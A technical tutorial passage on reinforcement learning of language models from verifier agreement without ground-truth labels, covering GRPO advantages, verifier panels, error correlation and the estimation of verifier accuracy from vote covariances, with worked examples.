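# Training a policy on agreement among verifiers, without ground-truth labels

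## What training on verifier agreement involves

Training on verifier agreement is a way to improve a language model by reinforcement learning without labels showing which of its answers are correct. Several imperfect checkers judge each answer. Their pattern of agreement gives a rough estimate of each checker's reliability, and their combined judgement determines the reward in place of a known correct answer. The method draws on earlier work in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and in statistics on estimating judges' error rates without knowing the truth.

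### Learning from a correctness reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so sampling from it several times can give different responses. Take the prompt "Find the remainder of 7^100 on division by 13". The answer is 9, because powers of 7 repeat every 12 steps modulo 13, 100 leaves 4 on division by 12, and 7^4 leaves 9 on division by 13. Suppose the policy produces five responses. Two reach 9. The other three reach 3 because they divide 100 by 12 and use the quotient, 8, as the exponent instead of the remainder, 4.

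A correctness reward gives 1 to each response ending in 9 and 0 to each ending in 3. Training then makes the rewarded responses more probable and the others less so. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO simply compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The advantage of response *i*, which sets the direction and strength of its push on the policy, is

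$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r* stands for the rewards of the whole group. In the example the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. Two brakes keep the update small: the algorithm clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and it charges a penalty for drift away from a reference copy of the model.

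Only differences within the group matter. If all five responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The denominator also makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of the five responses had earned the reward, its advantage would have been 2.0 instead of 1.22. When rewards contain mistakes, the only response accepted on a hard prompt may be wrong, and it then gets an unusually large push.

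### Why labels run out

This assumes that somebody knows the answer is 9. A ground-truth label is a trusted record of whether a response is correct. For short mathematical answers, one reference answer per question is enough, since a program can compare every response against it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question, using a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the pool produces about nine million responses, far more than people could grade by hand.

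Reference answers can be hard to obtain. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that each new task needs its own answer, test or preference judgement, that experts are expensive, and that open-ended tasks may have several valid responses. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that as models approach or pass human expertise in a field, reliable labels become hard to get from anyone at any price.

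### Verifiers and their votes

In *Beyond Strict Verification*, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky define a verifier as a function that scores responses. The definition is deliberately broad and includes Lean, a program that checks formal proofs and is nearly infallible on the narrow set of problems that people can write in its language. It also includes reward models (networks that output a numerical score, usually after training on human preferences) and language models prompted to act as judges. Reward models and judges work on almost anything but make many more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong responses.

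A threshold turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject. The table shows how three invented verifiers vote on the five responses above. The "correct" column is for the reader's reference and isn't available during training without labels.

| Response | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Majority of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
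| 2 | 9 | yes | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| 3 | 3 | no | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| 4 | 3 | no | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 5 | 3 | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The base rate is the share of the policy's responses that are correct, here two in five. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. Verifier A scores 100% on both. B has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%, because it accepts response 4. C has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 33%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. It is 100% for A, 83% for B and 42% for C, and a coin flip would average 50%. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a verifier that rejected everything would be right on three of these five responses while giving a trainer no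 information, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity and specificity over the responses that a particular model gives to a particular prompt, so both depend on the model and the prompt as well as the verifier. A judge that catches the confusion of quotient and remainder may miss a subtler mistake, so its specificity can fall as training removes the easy mistakes and leaves the hard ones. The base rate of correct responses also changes during training, and it rises if training works.

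A pseudo-label is an estimated label used in place of the ground truth. The simplest way to make one from the table is to take the majority vote, which gives the right label for every response except response 4. Even without the "correct" column, C looks less reliable than A and B, because A and B agree on four of the five responses, while C agrees with B on three and with A on only two. If a trainer gives C's vote less weight, the pseudo-label for response 4 depends mainly on A and B, which disagree, so it moves from "accept" to something near even odds. A pseudo-label is therefore often more useful as a probability than as a yes or no.

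Agreement between verifiers carries information about correctness because verifiers that track correctness agree more often than chance. A verifier that flips a coin agrees with any other verifier half the time. Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 68% of responses (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong). But two verifiers that share a blind spot also agree more than half the time, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

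### Three sources of agreement

Researchers use "agreement" for three different arrangements. In the first, outside verifiers read a response and score it, as in the table. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, whose system *Weaver* combines more than 30 reward models and judges, describe the principle as "trust the pattern of their agreement". The responses don't have to end in a short answer, so this arrangement can in principle cover proofs, explanations and code.

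In the second, independently trained models each solve the problem themselves, and the signal is how many reach the same final answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this on a fixed pool of 12 candidate answers per problem from one model, Qwen3-235B. The panel consisted of that model and three from other developers, and none of them saw the candidates. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel's most common answer was right on 17, the maximum possible because the pool held a correct candidate for only 17. A majority among repeated samples of one model got 11, and a model that scored its own candidates got 9. Thirty problems is a small test, and on 198 graduate-level science questions the panel's lead over the single-model majority shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which is within the noise. Liu attributes the panel's advantage to separately trained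 models making different mistakes, so that their wrong answers tend to differ. However, on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions.

The third source is the policy itself. *TTRL* (2025) samples many responses to a prompt, takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. This majority-vote reward adds little compute, because GRPO already draws a group of samples and no other model has to run. But Yang and colleagues note that the pseudo-label follows the policy's own distribution and has no independent guarantee of being right.

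Drawing more samples does not fix this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of the majority vote into random error from finite sampling and a bias that remains when the policy's most probable answer is wrong. In general, nobody can detect that bias without outside supervision. Suppose the policy in the example has a true probability of 0.6 of giving the wrong answer, 3, and otherwise answers 9. With five samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about 68% of the time. With 65 samples, the pseudo-label is more stable, but the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time.

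The effect on training is easy to work out for the five responses. These are the GRPO advantages under each kind of reward:

| Response | Correct? | Ground-truth reward | Majority of the three verifiers | Majority among the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1.22 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 2 | yes | +1.22 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 3 | no | −0.82 | −1.22 | +0.82 |
| 4 | no | −0.82 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
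| 5 | no | −0.82 | −1.22 | +0.82 |

One wrong pseudo-label from the verifiers reverses the update on response 4 and, by shifting the group mean, changes the size of the updates on the other four. Using the policy's own majority answer as the label reverses all five updates. The example's setup puts majority voting at a disadvantage. If three of the five responses had reached 9, the majority-vote reward would have matched the ground truth exactly, while verifiers B and C could still have made mistakes.

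The second and third sources can overlap. In *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), several models vote on the pseudo-label, with more weight given to models whose own samples agree, and training pushes the models towards the collective answer. As He and colleagues describe, both sources need a way to extract final answers and decide whether two of them match, which is possible in mathematics but not in many other tasks.

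From here on, "verifier agreement" means agreement among verifiers separate from the policy, unless the text says otherwise. The usual baseline is agreement among the policy's own samples. This baseline is demanding because it takes so little compute, and a panel of verifiers that can't beat it isn't worth the extra compute.

### Where the method comes from

The statistical half of the method dates from Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated how often individual clinicians recorded a patient's condition wrongly when the true condition was unavailable, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their data (R Documentation, *anesthesia {rater}*), five anaesthetists assessed 45 patients from a standard form, and one anaesthetist did so three times. Machine-learning researchers later asked the same question about classifiers. Parisi, Strino and colleagues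 (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, ranked classifiers of unknown quality from their predictions alone. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that three classifiers are enough to recover each one's accuracy if their errors are independent and they beat chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, recovered sensitivity and specificity separately. *Data Programming* (2016) used the idea to create training sets. Users write small, noisy, conflicting labelling programs, and a statistical model reconciles them. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built the first complete system for doing this. *Weaver* (2025) applied the approach to language-model verifiers, using labels on 1% of the data to set its thresholds, and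 *FUSE* (2026) used no labels. Both were designed to pick the best of several finished responses. Using such a score as a training reward is more demanding, because a mistake then changes the policy that produces the next batch of responses.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose the verifiers, run them on a sample of the policy's responses, and set the thresholds that turn scores into votes.
2. Estimate each verifier's sensitivity and specificity, together with the base rate, from how often the verifiers agree.
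3. Look for verifiers that make the same mistakes for the same reasons, and correct the estimates for them.
4. Combine the votes into a pseudo-label for each response, and check its quality before any training, if possible against a small set of ground-truth labels kept for that purpose.
5. Turn the pseudo-label into a reward, deciding among other things whether to pay out a probability or a flat 0 or 1.
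6. Train the policy with GRPO or a similar algorithm: sample a group of responses per prompt, collect the votes, compute rewards and advantages, update, repeat.
7. Watch for signs that the reward is rising while correctness is not. Re-estimate the verifiers as the policy changes, and stop or roll back the run if the two have come apart.

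## Choosing verifiers and turning their scores into votes

A panel of verifiers helps only if its members beat chance and make mistakes on different responses. Verifiers that beat chance are fairly easy to find, but ones whose mistakes differ are much rarer, and a trainer can't measure how much the mistakes differ without some labels.

### The candidates

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The usual loss for such a pair, named after Bradley and Terry, is

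$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_0 - s_1}\right)$$

where *s*₁ is the score of the preferred response and *s*₀ the score of the other. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and one reward model may give 3.2 to a response that another puts at −7. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and the lowest step score commonly serves as the score for the whole.

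*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full details of Weaver. Its judges reason in writing and end with a 1 or a 0. Its reward models came from the top of two public leaderboards, but leaderboard rank was a poor guide. Averaged over four benchmarks, the highest-ranked reward model picked a correct response from 100 candidates on 72.7% of questions. A majority vote among the same 100 responses was correct on 72.2%, and the plain average of the ten highest-ranked reward models on only 69.1%.

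Programs are even cheaper verifiers. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write Python programs to judge responses, rather than having it judge them directly. Each program scores one of six qualities, such as structure, readability or relevance to the question. Generating 52 programs cost about five cents, and they ran locally with no further calls to GPT-4o. On a dataset of human-style preferences, three programs combined reached about 59% accuracy, and all 52 reached 82.2%.

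Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) developed the idea further in *Codifying the Judge*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs from ten rubrics, then used a text comparison to remove near-duplicates. On each of five datasets, they used 500 labelled examples to set the programs' thresholds, discard those below 50% accuracy and keep the best of the rest. A program abstains when its scores for the two responses are too close. The final committees, each of fewer than twenty programs, averaged 78.1% accuracy, about the same as a 13-billion-parameter judge, and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 reached 85.7% accuracy.

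Both papers tested preference between two responses, not correctness. A program that rewards structure and relevance can't detect that a tidy solution to the 7^100 problem used the quotient as the exponent. The programs were also biased by formatting. Adding formatting such as markdown or emojis changed their verdicts in 23% of cases, more than for any of the nine language models compared, though editing the code reduced this to 14%. The order of the two responses never affected their verdicts. For training on correctness, programs are more useful if they test the response by running its code, substituting its answer back into the equation, or checking a formal proof.

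A model that solves the problem itself, like the members of Liu's panel, can also serve as a verifier. It votes "accept" if its final answer matches the response's. In GRPO, a solver needs fewer calls than a judge because it runs once per prompt, while a judge has to run once per response, or 64 times for a prompt with 64 responses.

### From scores to votes

Weaver combines reward-model scores, which are on arbitrary scales, with judges' scores of 0 or 1, so it first rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1. The paper describes two ways to do this. One maps the verifier's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. The other maps the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1, so that a single outlier can't compress the other scores into a narrow range.

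The threshold then matters a good deal. Suppose a reward model's rescaled scores for ten responses are 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.77, 0.73, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.20, and four of the ten are correct. A threshold of 0.5 accepts nine of them, so the votes give the trainer almost no information. A threshold of 0.8 accepts four, matching the base rate. They may not be the four correct responses, but the votes now separate more of the responses from each other.

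Matching the base rate requires knowing it, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate it from Weaver's labelled 1%, which they also use to choose thresholds. This labelled set contains five to ten questions per benchmark. The generating model answers each question 100 times, so one reference answer is enough to label 100 responses.

A base rate estimated from only five random problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points because the generating model's accuracy varies so much between problems. The model was right at least 90% of the time on 61% of the problems and at most 10% of the time on 7%.

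A small number of labels still improves accuracy. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Weaver picked a correct response on 79% of questions, averaged over four benchmarks. It reached 84% with 1% of questions labelled and 87% with 5%, and more labels didn't improve it further. (Another table in the same paper reports 87% with only 1% labelled.) The gain was largest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52% to 67% with 1% labelled and 73% with 5%.

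Turning scores into votes discards information. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on verifier outputs with plenty of labels, raw scores beat votes by 3 to 6 points on all five benchmarks they tried. A trainer with that many labels should keep the scores. There are two reasons to use votes instead. Weaver's label-free estimation method needs binary inputs, and a vote to accept, unlike a score of 0.8, means roughly the same thing from any verifier.

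Weaver then drops verifiers whose votes hardly vary. If it estimates that between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, it drops every verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. If the estimate is below 20%, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80%, and if the estimate is above 80%, only those that accept fewer than 20%.

A verifier that nearly always votes the same way adds little but noise. Bad verifiers can also make the estimation fail, because it needs most of the panel to beat chance. If their mistakes are unrelated, two verifiers that are each right 20% of the time agree on 68% of responses, the same rate as two that are each right 80% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show which pair is accurate.

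Dropping verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, and accuracy on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7%. The paper's text reports an average gain of 12.5%, but its table doesn't support that figure.

The rule has an obvious flaw, since a verifier that accepts half the responses at random passes it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets. This is sensible, but it uses labels beyond the claimed 1%.

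These settings also go out of date during training. A verifier that accepts 85% of responses is nearly useless when half of them are correct, but it may be excellent when 85% are. Weaver would drop the verifier in the first case and keep it in the second, so a trainer has to repeat the thresholding and filtering as the base rate of correct responses rises.

### Why the mistakes have to differ

If three verifiers are each right on 80% of responses and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% (all three are right on 51.2%, and exactly two are right on 38.4%). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single verifier, so the other two use compute without improving accuracy.

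Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between, due to Leslie Kish. Record each verifier's result on each response as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The error correlation φ of two verifiers is the correlation between their two lists, so it is 1 if they fail on exactly the same responses and 0 if their failures are unrelated. If *k* verifiers have the same error variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent verifiers has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

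$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

As the number of verifiers *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent verifiers levels off at 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand verifiers are worth less than 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and their most common answer served as the ground truth. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the mean error correlation was 0.391. The number of effective votes was therefore

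$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy to only 72.2%, and the method of Dawid and Skene, which uses no labels, lowered it to 70.7%.

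The task explains some of this. People often disagree about such sentence pairs, and 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the sample on which they disagreed most. The judges' shared "mistake" was sometimes a defensible reading. But ambiguity can't explain all of it. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labels agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the labels are more clear-cut. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

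Using judges from different developers reduced error correlation surprisingly little. Two judges from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

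### When the panel solves the problem itself

Liu measured error correlation among models that solve problems instead of judging answers. The average correlation across five mathematics and science benchmarks was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. By Kish's formula, four samples from one model count as 1.3 independent votes, and four models from different developers count as 1.7.

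The difference between 0.52 and 0.47 comes almost entirely from the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Without them, both averages are 0.49, and the Qwen models had the lower correlation on three of the other four benchmarks. Together with Kohli's figures, this suggests that using a different model matters a lot, and that choosing one from a different developer adds only a little.

Liu's panel had only 1.7 effective votes, but it did better than Kohli's, at least in mathematics. The table gives the share of problems on which each method picked a correct answer from the same 12 candidates. The four named verifiers are reward models or judges that their developers trained to assess mathematics.

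| Method | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Generating model scores its own candidates | 93.2% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Panel of solvers | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
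| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

AceMath, the strongest trained verifier, matched the panel on AIME 2024, and the difference between them on MATH-500 was within noise. The best evidence for the panel comes from 674 olympiad problems, where it scored 72.6% against 65.4% for the majority vote among the candidates. Liu also trained two small policies on the panel's answers, and their gains on MATH-500 were nearly as large as those from ground-truth labels.

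The panel did well despite correlated errors because models that fail on the same problem often give different wrong answers. Liu turns this into a formula. Each problem has its own probability *p* that a model solves it. Across problems, *p* follows a beta distribution (a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1) with mean *a*, the models' average accuracy. Its spread is such that the models' errors have correlation ρ. A model that fails gives one particular, tempting wrong answer with probability *s*, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other model gives. The chance that all *M* models agree on the wrong answer is then

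$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the chance that all *M* models fail, and *s^M* is the chance that they then all fall for the same answer. (This *k* measures how little problems vary in difficulty and has nothing to do with the *k* in Kish's formula.)

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.5 and a shared-misconception rate *s* of 0.5. Then *k* is 1 and (1 − *a*)*k* is 0.3, so the product is

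$$\frac{0.3}{1} \times \frac{1.3}{2} \times \frac{2.3}{3} \times \frac{3.3}{4} = 0.123$$

Multiplying by 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 gives a 0.0077 chance of a unanimous mistake, or about one problem in 130. If the errors were independent, the chance of four failures would be 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, and the chance of a unanimous mistake would be 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Correlation makes a unanimous mistake about fifteen times as likely.

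The formula also applies to verifiers that vote only to accept or reject. They can be wrong about a response in only one way, so *s* is 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that four such verifiers all return the same wrong verdict is 12.3%, sixteen times the figure for solvers. This largely explains why Kohli's judges, which had only two or three labels to choose from, gained so little from voting.

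Multiple-choice questions fall in between. With a single tempting wrong answer, the formula predicts unanimous errors on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the actual figure was 14.3%. The prediction drops to 15.5% if the formula allows for several popular wrong answers, with *s^M* replaced by the sum of the *M*-th powers of their shares.

### Six unanimous mistakes

On GPQA, the four models agreed on an answer marked wrong in 6 of 198 cases. Liu inspected all six and found that two were grading artefacts. In one, a titration problem, the models gave the right pH values, 4.26 and 8.52, but in a sentence instead of the expected format. In the other, the grader failed to match "1, 2, and 4" with "1, 2, 4".

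The remaining four, 2% of the questions, were real disagreements with the reference answer:

- All four models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1900 kJ/mol, where the reference answer was 11.44 kJ/g. These are the same quantity in different units.
- Given the energy of an absorption line from a distant source, all four linked it to the well-known 21 cm line of hydrogen. The reference answer was the cold atomic interstellar medium.
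- All four set up a problem about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- All four identified a fluorinated product correctly but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The models shared a convention or an assumption in each of these cases, and none of the errors looks like an arithmetic slip. Adding a fifth model that had learned the same convention would not have exposed it. The enthalpy case also shows that a shared "error" may be a disagreement with the answer key rather than a mistake.

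Liu's GPQA results are somewhat suspect. The panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about 37%, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 42.9% for a single answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. If two of six inspected errors were formatting problems, the grader probably rejected other correct answers too. The mathematics results look sounder. Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 problems, though another table in the paper implies two on MATH-500.

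### Putting a panel together

The policy should not be its own judge, since a model scoring its own candidates was among the weakest methods in Liu's comparison. The evidence favours using a few verifiers rather than many. In Kohli's data, panels of three judges provided 1.69 effective votes on average, panels of five provided 1.96, and all nine provided 2.18. Three is the minimum for estimating accuracy from agreement alone, and five leaves room to drop one. A larger pool is useful mainly when it will be filtered, as in Weaver.

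A weak or redundant member can make a panel less accurate. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them raised its accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made many of the same mistakes as Claude and GPT-4o. Liu also concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal in strength. But without labels, a trainer rarely knows which member is strongest.

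The number of model calls can depend on a problem's difficulty. Liu ran two models on every problem and ran the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four. On GPQA, the first two models disagreed on 70% of questions, so this saved few calls.

Mixing kinds of verifier seems more promising than adding more judges. A reward model that learned from human preferences, a solver that never sees the response and a program that executes code fail for different reasons. This argument is based on how they work, though, and none of these studies reports error correlations between verifiers of different kinds. The nearest evidence is from code, where Liu had four models write programs for 164 problems and counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on about 25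 test inputs. When all four agreed, the program passed separate tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they split.

A trainer can't choose a diverse panel by looking for verifiers with weakly correlated scores, because good verifiers should correlate through tracking correctness. If two verifiers are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes and a base rate of one half, their votes have a correlation of 0.36. Across Weaver's larger verifiers, the average correlation between scores was only 0.03. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take this as a sign of useful diversity, but one would expect a figure near zero from verifiers that barely track correctness.

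The correlation between the verifiers' mistakes has to be low, and the trainer needs correct answers to identify those mistakes. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized with 200 to 300 labelled items, and Liu also recommends a few hundred. That is far fewer labels than reinforcement learning would otherwise use, but more than the five or ten questions Weaver needs to set its thresholds. The result holds only for the panel, policy and kind of problem on which the trainer measured it.

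## Estimating each verifier's accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three verifiers vote on 10,000 of the policy's responses, and nobody knows which responses are correct. The trainer can only count how often each combination of votes occurs. From these counts, the trainer has to work out the last column, which gives the probability that a response with that combination of votes is correct.

| Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Responses | Probability correct |
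|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 1,554 | 0.97 |
| accept | accept | reject | 746 | 0.87 |
| accept | reject | accept | 546 | 0.69 |
| reject | accept | accept | 546 | 0.31 |
| accept | reject | reject | 554 | 0.29 |
| reject | accept | reject | 954 | 0.08 |
| reject | reject | accept | 1,554 | 0.03 |
| reject | reject | reject | 3,546 | 0.01 |

These are the expected counts if 30% of the responses are correct, the first verifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the second 0.8 and the third 0.7, and the verifiers are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once we know whether a response is correct, knowing one verifier's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

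The trainer wants to recover seven numbers: the three verifiers' sensitivities, their three specificities and the base rate. The counts of the eight possible verdict combinations have a known total, so they provide seven independent values, just enough for the seven unknowns. Two verifiers would provide only three independent values for five unknowns.

### What the covariances reveal

A vote to accept counts as +1 and a vote to reject as −1. The true label *Y* is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, and *b* is the share of correct responses minus the share of wrong ones, here 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Verifier *i* has sensitivity ψ, specificity η, balanced accuracy *p* = (ψ + η)/2 and average vote μ.

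Its average vote is 2ψ − 1 on correct responses and 1 − 2η on wrong ones. The gap between the two is 2(ψ + η − 1), or 2(2*p* − 1). Since *Y* itself rises by 2 between wrong and correct, the average vote of verifier *i*, given *Y*, is

$$E[f_i \mid Y] - \mu_i = (2p_i - 1)(Y - b)$$

A verifier's votes therefore follow correctness with strength 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect verifier. Under conditional independence, two verifiers' votes move together only because both follow *Y*. The variance of *Y* is 1 − *b*², so

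$$\text{cov}(f_i, f_j) = (1 - b^2)(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Parisi and colleagues prove the same result by writing out every combination of two votes.

The trainer can compute the left-hand side from the counts. Verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses and disagree on 26%, so the average product of their votes is 0.48. They accept 34% and 38% of responses, so their average votes are −0.32 and −0.24. The covariance is 0.48 − (−0.32)(−0.24) = 0.4032. The same calculation gives 0.2688 for verifiers 1 and 3, and 0.2016 for verifiers 2 and 3.

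Now let *v* = √(1 − *b*²) × (2*p* − 1), so that each covariance is a product of two *v*'s. Multiplying two covariances that involve verifier 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only verifier 1:

$$v_1^2 = \frac{0.4032 \times 0.2688}{0.2016} = 0.5376, \qquad v_1 = 0.733$$

Likewise, *v*₂ = 0.550 and *v*₃ = 0.367. We can rank the verifiers from these numbers, and their values of 2*p* − 1 are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2. We can't calculate the accuracies, because *b* is still unknown. Assuming a base rate of one half would give verifier 1 a balanced accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.90.

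With more than three verifiers, there are more equations than unknowns. Five verifiers have ten covariances, and because of sampling noise, no set of five *v*'s fits all ten exactly. Parisi and colleagues take logarithms, which turns each product into a sum, and find the best fit by least squares. A verifier's covariance with itself has to be left out because it equals 1 − μ² rather than *v*² (0.90 rather than 0.54 for verifier 1).

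### The base rate from three votes at once

A third moment supplies *b*. For each response, multiply together the three votes' deviations from their averages, then average the products over all the responses. Conditional independence of all three verifiers gives

$$T = -2b(1 - b^2)(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)(2p_3 - 1)$$

because the third central moment of *Y* is −2*b*(1 − *b*²). It measures lopsidedness. When correct responses are rare, good verifiers mostly reject together and now and then accept together, which makes *T* positive. When correct responses are common, *T* is negative, and at a base rate of one half it is zero.

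The counts give *T* = 0.1290. Dividing by *v*₁*v*₂*v*₃ = 0.1478 cancels the accuracies and leaves a quantity α that depends only on *b*:

$$\alpha = \frac{-2b}{\sqrt{1 - b^2}} = 0.873, \qquad b = \frac{-\alpha}{\sqrt{4 + \alpha^2}} = -0.4$$

The base rate is (1 + *b*)/2 = 0.3, as it should be. Dividing each *v* by √(1 − 0.16) = 0.917 gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the balanced accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

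Jaffe and colleagues, who worked out this step, give another way to find *b*. They try a grid of values, compute the sensitivities and specificities each value implies, and keep the value that makes the observed votes most probable. In their simulations with ten classifiers, this was more accurate than the third-moment method. The grid search assumes all the verifiers are jointly independent given correctness, while the third-moment method needs independence only within each group of three.

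### Sensitivity and specificity separately

Balanced accuracy hides whether a verifier is lenient or strict. To separate the two, set *Y* to +1 and then to −1 in the formula for the average vote:

$$2\psi - 1 = \mu + (1 - b)(2p - 1), \qquad 1 - 2\eta = \mu - (1 + b)(2p - 1)$$

Replacing 2*p* − 1 with *v*/√(1 − *b*²) and rearranging gives

$$\psi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mu + v\sqrt{\frac{1-b}{1+b}}\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mu + v\sqrt{\frac{1+b}{1-b}}\right)$$

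The two ratios are reciprocals. For verifier 1, their square roots are 1.528 and 0.655, so ψ = ½(1 − 0.32 + 1.12) = 0.9 and η = ½(1 + 0.32 + 0.48) = 0.9.

In FUSE, Lee and colleagues restate both formulas from Jaffe and colleagues but mistakenly print (1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*) in each. The original formulas are correct. In the example, the misprinted formula gives verifiers 1 and 2 specificities of 122% and 104%, which are impossible. It gives verifier 3 a specificity of 86%, which looks plausible but is 16 points too high.

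### The mirror-image solution

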